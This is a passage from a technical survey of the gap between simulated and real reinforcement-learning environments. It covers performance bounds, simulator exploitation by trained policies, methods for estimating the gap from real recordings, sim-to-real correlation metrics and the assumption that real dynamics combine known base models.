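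$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\le H-(1-\varepsilon_R)\,\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)^H\Big)$$

For the omitted fault, this formula gives exactly the real difference of 21.2, so no smaller bound can hold for every pair of environments with the same errors. The two versions agree for small errors and separate quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. With 100 steps and correct rewards:

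| L1 error $\varepsilon$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| 0.01 | 24.75 | 21.2 |
| 0.02 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 0.1 | 247.5 | 80.1 |

In the last row, the lemma's bound on the difference between the two returns is 247.5, although both returns lie between 0 and 100. The tight bound never exceeds the largest possible difference, but it is still not much use when $\varepsilon$ is large. For the simulator that moves the block 1 cm instead of 2 cm, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the tight bound is 9, when the largest possible difference is 10.

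The tight bound for discounted tasks is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$. Lobel and Parr interpret the transition error as a reduction in the discount factor. Discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to ending the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the error raises that probability. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_R=0$, the tight bound is 33.1 and the older one is 49.5.

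### The Wasserstein version and the cliff edge

The Wasserstein distance, unlike total variation, depends on how far off the outcomes are, but it limits the loss of reward only if the value function is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most some constant $L_V$ per unit of distance. The transition error at each step is then at most $L_V$ times the Wasserstein distance. Lei and colleagues assume that every policy's value function is Lipschitz, and bound the performance gap by $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}L_V\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest Wasserstein distance over all states and actions. The explicit horizon factor is smaller than the lemma's $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but $L_V$ can itself grow with the horizon, since a small displacement now may affect every later reward.

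One can derive a value for $L_V$ if the dynamics and rewards are smooth. Asadi and colleagues suppose that two nearby states move apart by at most a factor $K$ per step, and show that a one-step error of $\Delta$ becomes at most $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$ after $n$ steps. For the block, $K$ is 1, and an error of 1 cm per push does become 6 cm after six pushes. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the analysis to learned rewards and to policies that react to the state:

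$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_R(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\Delta$$

Here $L_f$, $L_R$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. The policy matters because it may choose different actions in two nearby states, which drives them further apart. The bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$. Timor and colleagues tested it on 525 configurations with deterministic dynamics, and it held in every one. It was nearly exact in a few cases, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual difference, so it is a poor forecast of that difference.

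If the value function jumps, as it can at a cliff edge, it has no finite Lipschitz constant $L_V$. Suppose the track ends in a drop at 100 cm, the reward at position $x$ is $x/100$, and a fallen block earns nothing. With finely adjustable pushes, the best simulated policy parks the block right at the edge. If real pushes carry it 1 mm further, the block falls and the policy loses all the remaining reward, even though the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 cm. A simulator ten times more accurate would do no better, because the block would still fall. Noise in the last push makes the expected reward less sensitive to such errors. If the push varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a 1 mm error changes the chance of falling by at most 4 percentage points.

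The value function can fail to be Lipschitz even when the dynamics and reward are smooth. Harder and Peitz (2024) show in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* that, with a Lipschitz reward, the value function is Lipschitz if nearby trajectories separate by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$ per step. For $\gamma=0.99$, that allows differences to grow by only about 1 percent per step. Beyond this, they can guarantee only a weaker kind of continuity, which permits infinitely steep slopes. In one of their examples, the dynamics map $x$ to $x^L$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and the reward is $x$. When $L$ exceeds $1/\gamma$, the slope of the value function grows without bound as $x$ approaches 1.

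### Large gaps that cost nothing

These are all upper bounds, so the actual loss may be far below them, or zero. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, imagine a real environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the next state badly, but every policy earns exactly the same return in it as in the real environment.

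A simulator can also get the returns badly wrong and still lead to the best policy. In the spring task from earlier, a firm shove earns a reward of 1 but may jam the block permanently. The table varies the real chance of a jam and the reward for a gentle shove, which never jams the block. In every case, the policy is the one that performs best in the simulator over 100 steps.

| Error in the simulator | Pay for a gentle shove | Total variation | Simulated return | Real return | Transfer loss |
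|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a 0.5% chance of jamming | 0.95 | 0.005 | 100 | 78.8 | 16.4 |
| Omits a 0.5% chance of jamming | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 | 78.8 | 0 |
| Omits a jam after every firm shove | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Omits only the static; a firm shove jams 0.5% of the time | 0.95 | almost 1 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0 |

With the gentle shove at 0.5, shoving firmly is still the best choice despite the jams, so leaving the jams out of the model makes the predicted return wrong but doesn't change the decision. At 0.95, the same omission leads to the wrong decision. If every firm shove jams the block, the real return is 1 instead of the simulated 100, but no policy could have earned more.

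A measured distance therefore limits the loss without predicting it. It also can't rank simulators reliably: with the gentle shove at 0.95, the simulator that lacks the static has by far the larger total variation but produces the better policy. The loss depends on whether the error changes which policy looks best. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value is right if the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than twice the largest value error. Otherwise the loss is at most twice that error. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the second row, always shoving firmly really earns 78.8 and always shoving gently earns 50. The lead of 28.8 is less than 42.4, twice the error of 21.2, but the choice is still right because the error favours the policy that was already best.

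Averaging the distance over visited states helps only partly. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the average total variation over the states and actions a policy visits in the model. But bounding the transfer loss requires this average for both the trained policy and the policy that performs best in the real environment, and nobody knows in advance which states and actions the second policy will visit.

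### Why the simulated return tends to be too high

Training selects the policy with the highest simulated return, which may be high because the policy is good or because the simulator overestimates its return. Suppose ten policies each really earn 50, and the simulator's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated return among the ten will be about 58 on average. Among a thousand such policies, it will be about 66. Reinforcement learning searches through far more policies, but their errors are usually correlated, so the overestimate grows more slowly.

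The bias has a short proof. Assume that the simulator's errors are fair, in the sense that over all the ways the simulator could have turned out, each fixed policy's simulated return averages to its real return. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)\big]\ge\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)\big]=J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)\ge\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\big]$$

On average, the simulated return of the chosen policy exceeds its real return by at least the transfer loss. A particular simulator can still underestimate a policy's return, as the 1 cm simulator does for the policy that pushes until the block is on the mark.

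Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the *simulation optimization bias*. For domain randomization with $n$ simulators, the bias is the expected value of the best average return on those $n$ simulators, minus the best expected return over the whole distribution of simulators. It is never negative, and it shrinks on average as $n$ grows, because a policy trained on more simulators is less able to exploit the peculiarities of any one. Muratore et al. estimate the bias to decide when to stop training. But the result assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulator in the distribution omits the jam, drawing more of them will not stop the simulated return from overstating the real one.

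Besides luck in the selection, a policy's reward in the model can be too high because training actively searches for errors that raise it. *RENEW* (2026) calls this *model exploitation*. In the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues cite a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. On hardware, such solutions can damage the robot or break a safety limit. Good average accuracy offers little protection because, as Dann and colleagues point out, a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

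*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a good enough model could prevent exploitation, and calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the available policies include all small adjustments to some policy's action probabilities, two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. In the proof, if a small change to a policy raises its return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. If no such change exists for any policy, one of these two exceptions must hold. The same result holds when only nearly optimal policies are available.

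That sounds worse than it is, because the definition counts reversals of any size. The paper therefore also derives a *safe horizon*, within which the two models never prefer opposite policies by more than a tolerance $c$ each. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst-case total variation of $\delta$, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{(1+c)+\sqrt{(1-c)^2+4c/\delta}}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is never less than $\sqrt{c/\delta}$. With $\delta=0.005$ and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is about 15 steps.

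Short horizons may also explain why exploitation sometimes does not appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a method that plans inside a learned model, showed only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum, in a test of three training runs with ten episodes each. The paper suggests this is probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step, which gives it a chance to correct for the model's errors.

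## Estimating the gap from real data

The distances and bounds so far assume the real transition function is known. In practice, engineers have only recordings of the real system, and the sensors often don't measure the full state. Some methods use these recordings to estimate the model gap. Others instead compare how policies score in simulation and in reality.

### Replaying the same commands

The most direct method is to record a series of actions on the real system, feed them to the simulator from the same starting state, and measure how far the two paths drift apart. Aljalbout and colleagues list this replay error among the metrics in use. The simulator runs the recorded actions *open-loop*, meaning they do not respond to what happens in the simulation. For the 1 cm simulator, the error builds up to 6 cm over six pushes. If the engineer resets the simulator to the recorded position before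 each push, the error is 1 cm every time, which is closer to the one-step error in the bounds.

Replay works well for a robot arm bolted to a table but much less well for legged robots. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) explains that a walking robot is so sensitive to its starting state that the simulated and real paths soon separate even under identical actions. The error is then of little use for identifying which parameter is wrong. Resetting the simulator helps, but it requires measuring the position and velocity of the robot's body, usually with a motion-capture system.

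Frequent resets can also mislead. In a test between two simulators, Dao and Fern fitted small neural networks to correct one of them, a single step at a time. The corrections moved that simulator further from its target, and policies given more training in it did worse than the original policy.

### Comparing distributions of sensor readings

Dao and Fern's own method doesn't require time alignment. They run the same policy in simulation and on the robot, and pool the readings from each. For each joint, they sort the real and simulated readings, pair them in order and average the differences, which gives the Wasserstein distance for a single variable. They do this for joint positions, joint velocities and the policy's actions, and add up the results. A search algorithm then adjusts the simulator until the total is small. Their real data came from 64 four-second runs on a four-legged Unitree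 Go2, a little over four minutes.

They first tested the method between two simulators, where they knew the true values of six parameters for the friction and motor inertia of the joints. On clean data, time-aligned matching recovered all six almost exactly, while the Wasserstein method estimated one friction value as 0.116 instead of 0.1. With heavy motor noise and timing errors of up to 0.1 seconds, the Wasserstein method did better. When both methods used only joint readings, the average error was 18.7 percent for the Wasserstein method and 86.3 percent for time-aligned matching. Time-aligned matching with full knowledge of the body's motion had an average error of 37.8 percent. A single friction value accounts for much of the 86.3 percent. Without it, the average errors from joint readings alone are about 13 percent for the Wasserstein method and 31 percent for time-aligned matching,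 so the Wasserstein method's advantage is smaller but still there.

On the real robot, Dao and Fern tied a spring to one hind leg. The original policy drifted by more than 2 m in some four-second tests and failed when told to walk sideways in one direction. After they corrected the simulator and trained the policy further in it, the robot completed every test and drifted by roughly half a metre at most. They also had the robot walk on its hind legs, without the spring. Forward drift in the worst sideways test fell from 1.2 m to 0.2 m, but in one turning test the drift grew from almost nothing to about 0.3 m.

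Pooling the readings discards their order, and treating each joint separately loses information about how the joints move together. A robot that hops on both hind legs at once and one that alternates legs could produce identical distributions for every joint. Dao and Fern expect this to matter little, because the robot's body and its controller largely determine how the joints move together, and the joint velocities restore some of the timing information.

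Distributions can also help locate a mismatch. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, flew an eight-rotor drone on five real flights. They estimated the wind from how the drone drifted when it had no position to hold, then repeated the flights in simulation with that wind. On the four flights along an E-shaped path, the real drone strayed 1.18 m on average from the line between waypoints, compared with 0.49 m in simulation.

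To find the cause, they compared the real and simulated distributions of each measurement using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. Horizontal positions and velocities matched well on these flights. The largest mismatch was in yaw, the direction the drone faces, and it came from a software setting rather than the physics. The real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint, while the simulated drone always faced the same way.

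Coursey and colleagues also trained a neural network on simulated flights to predict the next state, and plotted its errors along the real flight paths. The errors were largest when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one. The network was trained on few simulated flights with the drone facing south, so it might have predicted badly there even if the simulator's transitions were correct. Starting the simulator from the recorded states would test it more fairly.

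### Learning the ratio of transition probabilities

The 2021 method of Katdare and colleagues, which reweights simulated runs to predict a policy's real return, needs the ratio of real to simulated probability for every transition. They estimate it by training a function $g$, here a neural network, to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(x_i^{\text{sim}}\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log g\big(x_i^{\text{real}}\big)$$

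where each $x_i$ is a sample from simulated or real data. An outcome with probability $q$ in simulation and $p$ in reality contributes $qg-p\log g$ on average, which is smallest at $g=p/q$. One network learns this ratio for triples of state, action and next state, and another learns it for pairs of state and action. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels any difference in how often the two data sets visit a state, which leaves the ratio of transition probabilities.

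This method can evaluate a policy without running it on the real system. Recordings of other behaviour are enough if they include the kinds of transition the policy will cause. But the error in the ratio shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Katdare and colleagues tried the method on a real Kinova arm, which a simple controller moved to five goals. The arm's actual return was −0.911. The simulator alone predicted −1.181, an error of about 30 percent, and the reweighted simulator predicted −1.095, an error of about 20 percent. The two predictions differ by less than the standard deviation of either, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. In a grid-world test, the learned ratios sometimes gave better predictions than the exact ones, presumably because errors cancelled. Katdare and colleagues suggest this may happen because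 nothing forces the learned ratios to average to 1 over simulated outcomes, as the true ratios must.

### An error bound for every state

A safety engineer may want a limit on the error in each state instead of an average. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, look for a function $\gamma_i$ that satisfies

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w[\hat f_i(x,u,w)]-f_i(x,u)\,\big|\le\gamma_i(x,u)$$

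for every state $x$, action $u$ and state coordinate $i$. Here $f$ is the model's prediction of the next state, $\hat f$ is the next state of the target system, and $w$ is noise.

They choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one. From each sample, they try each action 1,000 times on the target system and average the results. An optimisation program then finds the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the observed errors plus a margin $\delta$ for noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average of $n$ runs misses the true mean by more than $\delta$ is at most the variance divided by $n\delta^2$. Finally, they raise the function by a second noise margin, and by $\epsilon$ times a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between samples.

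A controller can treat the bounded error as a disturbance and keep enough distance from obstacles to allow for it. For the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, a controller based on an earlier bound that ignored noise collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while one based on the new bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

However, the study has no hardware data, because the target system in its tests was also a simulator. The method also requires placing the system in any chosen state and repeating the same action a thousand times, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a robot.

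The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the average next state and relies on variances and Lipschitz constants that Sangeerth and colleagues estimate from data. For the TurtleBot, they give a probability of about 96 percent that the bound holds. But the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and action at a time, so it does not show that the bound holds at all the states of a run at once. The bound is also very loose, since it allows a position error of about 0.11 m per 0.01-second step, in which the robot can move at most 0.01 m.

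### Reading the gap off a latent space

Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to translate simulated and real observations into a shared *latent space*, an internal representation in which one model predicts the transitions of both environments. Another network, $m$, maps the latent state of a real observation to the one the same observation would have in the simulator. Initially, $m$ leaves states unchanged. If the two environments behave differently, training should push the two latent states apart, and Lin and Sun estimate the gap as the average distance that $m$ then moves a state.

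Lin and Sun tested this only in simulation, on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure. The standard version stood in for reality, and versions with stronger gravity, a longer torso or longer thighs served as simulators. With one set of recorded data, the estimated gap was:

| Change in the simulator | 1.05× | 1.1× | 1.5× | 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.36 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 20.7 |
| Torso length | 3.1 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 30.8 |
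| Thigh length | 13.4 | 0.79 | 248 | 385 |

The estimate mostly grows with the size of the change, but it is a poor way to compare different kinds of change. At 1.5×, the estimate is 37 times as large for thigh length as for gravity. Yet stronger gravity reduced the return more when Lin and Sun moved a policy from the standard version to the altered ones. The return fell from 11,810 to 8,037 with longer thighs and to 4,895 with stronger gravity. The estimates also depend on the recordings and were generally smaller with a second data set. The distance has no physical unit and no known link to the return, so it can at best rank versions of the same simulator.

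### Comparing returns directly

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* points out that making one part of a simulator more accurate does not show that a policy will behave the same way in simulation and in reality. Of the 235 driving studies it reviews, only 61 report metrics from more than one of four categories: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

Measuring the performance gap avoids this problem, since it only requires running the same policy in simulation and on the real system. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates surgical robot policies in a learned simulator, reports the *mean bias error*, the signed gap averaged over many paired evaluations. This average can hide large errors, because an overestimate for one policy cancels an underestimate for another. Real trials are also expensive. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 20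 trials determine the success rate only to within about ±22 percentage points.

Averages also hide differences in spread, so Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) compare whole distributions of returns in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*. For each of four models of how a guppy responds to a companion, they trained a policy that steers a robotic fish to lead a simulated guppy to a series of goals. They ran each policy with live guppies in 18 trials of 15 minutes. The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the number of goals reached was 51.3 for the crudest model, in which the guppy always follows, 34.9 and 29.9 for the two rule-based models, and 7.8 for a neural network trained on recordings of guppies.

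This test can expose errors that a comparison with recorded paths misses, because each policy exploits the responses its model predicts, and live fish may not respond that way. But the model with the smallest gap did not produce the best policy on every measure. For the goals that the live fish reached, the policy from one rule-based model took 36 seconds on average, while the policy from the neural network took 61.

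### Correlation and ranking reversals

Engineers often use a simulator to choose between policies, and for that they need the right order more than the right scores. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the simulated scores $x_i$ and real scores $y_i$ of a set of policies:

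$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Researchers scanned a laboratory room in three obstacle layouts and tested nine navigation policies both on a wheeled robot and in the scanned copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

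Part of the cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stopped on contact. With sliding switched off and no simulated motor noise, the correlation rose to 0.844. Kadian and colleagues also ranked the policies by a score that rewards short paths. On that score, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

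The improved correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulator setting that produced it was chosen as the best of 22 using the same nine policies. It is also imprecise because nine policies is a small sample. By the usual approximation, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97.

The correlation and the performance gap can disagree completely, as these invented success rates show:

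| Real scores (%) | Simulated scores (%) | Largest performance gap (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 80 | 10, 25, 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 80, 81, 82 | 82, 81, 80 | 2 | −1 |
| 0, 80, 81, 82 | 0, 82, 81, 80 | 2 | 0.999 |

The first row resembles a result in *DREAM* (2026), where a reconstructed scene underestimated success rates by 7 to 14 points in nearly every case but preserved the comparison between policies. In the last row, adding one very poor policy raises the correlation from −1 to almost 1, although the simulator still ranks the three good policies in the wrong order.

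Recent studies report much higher correlations than Kadian and colleagues first found. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 between a learned simulator and a real-world leaderboard of eight robot policies, and finds that the correlation rises with the number of trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 over three manipulation tasks. Its data points combine four policies with several difficulty levels, so part of that correlation may only reflect that harder conditions lower performance in both simulation and the real world.

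*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators using the same five vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.79 for REALM, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. The correlations varied a lot with the test conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in exactly the right order when the wording of the instruction changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the lighting or image quality changed.

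The correlation depends on the policies as well as the simulator. Training the policies a little further on demonstrations from REALM raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes in conditions hurt the policies most.

The same study also reports the *mean maximum rank violation*, which weights reversals by the real difference in score. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that the measure takes, for each policy, the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. The measure also limits how much can be lost by choosing the policy that the simulator ranks first. If that policy is not really the best, it and the true best policy each add at least the real difference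 between them to the sum being averaged. With $N$ policies, the loss is therefore at most $N/2$ times the measure. For REALM, with five policies and an average violation of 0.030, the loss is at most 7.5 percentage points of success on average.

REALM and VLA-Arena were equally good at picking the best policy. Both ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, and in the real world it ranked first under three and second under the fourth.

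Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, use the term *performance flip* for cases where the policy that ranks highest in simulation does worse than other policies on the real car. They describe this as a recurring problem in racing but give no counts. They attribute it to optimisation that exploits overly smooth dynamics or perfect sensing in the simulator. Computing delays make the problem worse. At 10 m/s, a car travels half a metre during a 50-millisecond delay, so a controller that brakes at the last moment can perform best in a simulator that omits delays but crash on the track.

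This also limits what we can infer from a measured correlation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested policies that had not learned by trial and error in the simulators being evaluated, so they had had little opportunity to exploit those simulators' errors. A policy later trained with reinforcement learning in the same simulator may well exploit them, as the sliding robots did.

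### States the data never reached

These estimates cover only the states and actions in the data. The short-track simulator, for example, would pass every check against recordings of a policy that stops at 6 cm, but a new policy that is still pushing at 8 cm would run into an unmeasured error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* calls this danger *false confidence*, meaning that a simulator misses failures that occur in reality. It distinguishes this from *false alarms*, which waste effort on failures that exist only in the simulator.

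A short calculation shows when an estimate carries over. Let $\Delta_\pi$ be the average one-step distance over the states and actions that the old policy $\pi$ visits on the real system. If the new policy $\pi'$ visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the old one, then

$$\Delta_{\pi'}\le C\,\Delta_\pi$$

If the new policy visits even one pair that the old one never did, no finite $C$ exists and the data give no bound. Further assumptions, such as the Lipschitz constants of Sangeerth and colleagues, can provide one, but the recordings cannot confirm those assumptions for pairs that were never recorded.

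Even in states the data cover, rare outcomes can be missing. If a firm shove jams the block 1 percent of the time, an engineer needs about 300 shoves for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one jam. At 0.5 percent, the engineer needs about 600.

Learned models are especially unreliable outside their training data. Lin and Sun's model predicted well only near the recorded states, and elsewhere its error was larger than a random model's. A correction with more physical structure can do better. Dao and Fern's robot could not walk sideways at full speed with the spring on its leg, so they recorded data at lower speeds. This data was still enough, probably because their correction adds a torque that depends only on how the joint is moving, and slow and fast walking share many joint movements.

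The same method failed on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell over every time it tried to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, and the fitted simulator did not reproduce the fall. Adding the falls to the data did not help, because a robot can fall in many ways. The search could also match the recorded falls by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason, and a policy trained in that simulator would learn to avoid the wrong problem.

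When the first policy works at least partly, Dao and Fern's procedure lets the engineer repeat the cycle by training in the corrected simulator, recording the new policy on the robot, and fitting the simulator again. Each round measures the gap in the states the latest policy visits, but requires more time on the real system.

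## The assumption that real dynamics are a combination of known models

Many theories make predictions about states missing from the recordings by assuming that the real system is one of the base models or a combination of them. If the combination's weights are the same in every state, an engineer can estimate them from the recorded states and use them in all the others. The assumption also leaves far less to learn. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries, but a combination of five base models has only five weights.

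### Four versions

Let $P_1,\dots,P_K$ be the transition functions of the base models, and $P^*$ that of the real system. The assumption comes in four versions:

| Version | Real transition function | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Member | $P^*=P_k$ for some $k$ | None |
| Fixed mixture (convex hull) | $P^*=\sum_k w_k P_k$ | Non-negative, sum to 1, the same for every state and action |
| State-dependent mixture | $P^*=\sum_k w_k(s,a)\,P_k$ | Non-negative, sum to 1, may vary with state and action |
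| Span | $P^*=\sum_k c_k P_k$ | Any sign, the same for every state and action |

Chen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both assume that the real system is a member of the set of models. *A Meta Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Self-Adaptive System* (Zhang, Tei and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that the distance from the real system to the nearest base model shrinks to zero as the model base grows. It measures this distance by adding up squared differences in transition probabilities and rewards.

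For a given model base, a member is a fixed mixture with all the weight on one model. A fixed mixture is a special case of both the state-dependent mixture and the span, neither of which implies the other. Suppose one simulated coin lands heads with probability 0.4 in every state, and another with probability 0.6. If the real coin has probability 0.4 in one state and 0.6 in another, it is a state-dependent mixture but lies outside the span, because fixed weights give the same probability in both states. A real coin with probability 0.7 in every state lies in the span but is not a mixture of either kind.

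### The formula of Modi and colleagues, and the error θ

Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, write the state-dependent mixture as

$$P^W(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[W\phi(s,a)\big]_k\,P_k(s'\mid s,a),\qquad R^W(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[W\phi(s,a)\big]_k\,R_k(\cdot\mid s,a)$$

The feature map $\phi$ turns each state-action pair into $d$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Each of the $d$ columns of the matrix $W$ is a set of mixture weights for the $K$ base models. In the simplest case, $\phi$ divides the track into $d$ regions, and each region has its own column of weights. With a single region, the formula reduces to the fixed mixture.

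Multiplying out the formula gives a sum of the products $\phi_j(s,a)P_k(s'\mid s,a)$ with constant coefficients $W_{kj}$. The state-dependent mixture is therefore in the span of these $dK$ products, although it may be outside the span of the $K$ base models. This is why *Learning Stochastic Shortest Path with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) lists the state-dependent mixture as a special case of the *linear mixture MDP*, the usual name for the span version.

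Modi and colleagues don't require the real system to fit the formula exactly. They define the misspecification error as the worst remaining mismatch under the best choice of weights:

$$\theta=\min_{W}\max_{s,a}\Big(\big\|P^*(\cdot\mid s,a)-P^W(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1+\big\|R^*(\cdot\mid s,a)-R^W(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big)$$

If $\theta=0$, the real system satisfies realizability. The reward term compares the distributions of real and simulated rewards, because rewards can be random. When rewards are fixed, even a small difference, such as a real reward of 0.50 and a simulated one of 0.51, gives the term its largest possible value, 2.

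The same weights must also fit both transitions and rewards. Suppose one simulator of the block has the right push distance but the mark in the wrong place, and another has the right mark but the wrong push distance. Fitting the transitions requires putting all the weight on the first simulator, while fitting the rewards requires putting it all on the second. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict by modelling the surroundings, the robot's abilities and the user's goal separately, then creating a base model for every combination of the three. In their example, three layouts, two motor speeds and three goals give 18 base models.

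### What negative weights add

Mixing the coins with heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 can only give a probability between those two values. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give 0.7:

$$-0.5\times0.4+1.5\times0.6=0.7$$

Now suppose that in another state the same two models have heads probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2. The same weights give

$$-0.5\times0.95+1.5\times0.2=-0.175,$$

which is not a probability. A real system that lies in the span must therefore have different weights.

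These two states leave little room for negative weights. Let the second model's weight be $c$ and the first's $1-c$. The heads probability in the second state is then $0.95-0.75c$, which lies between 0 and 1 only if $c$ is between about −0.07 and 1.27. This limits the heads probability in the first state to between about 0.39 and 0.65, only slightly wider than the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that an ordinary mixture allows. If some outcome is possible in only one of the base models, that model's weight cannot be negative. So when the base models disagree strongly somewhere, the span adds little to the convex hull.

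The weights in this example sum to 1, as they must for ordinary transition functions, because each function's probabilities sum to 1. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls the set of all such combinations the *affine hull*. It uses "extrapolation" for points in the affine hull but outside the convex hull, and "hyperpolation" for points outside both.

Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, also allow components that are not probability distributions. They argue that some families of models can be described compactly only with such components.

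### Mixing probabilities does not average the physics

An equal mixture of the two simulators moves the block 1 cm half the time and 3 cm half the time. The real block moves 2 cm. No weights, positive or negative, can produce that move, because it has zero probability in both simulators. A third simulator with a friction value between theirs would produce it.

The size of the simulator family therefore matters a great deal. The real track is a member of Chen and colleagues' set if that set contains a simulator for every push distance from 1 to 3 cm, but it isn't even in the span of a base that contains only the simulators for 1 cm and 3 cm.

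The Wasserstein distance shows how much mixing can help when the real system is deterministic. Let $y$ be the real next state, and let $\delta_y$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on $y$. There is only one way to pair simulated outcomes with real ones, since every simulated outcome has to go to $y$. The distance is therefore the average distance from the simulated outcomes to $y$:

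$$W_1\Big(\sum_k w_kP_k,\ \delta_y\Big)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_k}\big[d(x,y)\big]=\sum_k w_k\,W_1(P_k,\delta_y)$$

A weighted average is never smaller than its smallest term, so at a single state and action no mixture is closer to reality than the best base model. In the block example, both simulators and every mixture of them are off by 1 cm. The same holds for total variation, which here is the probability that the model assigns to outcomes other than $y$.

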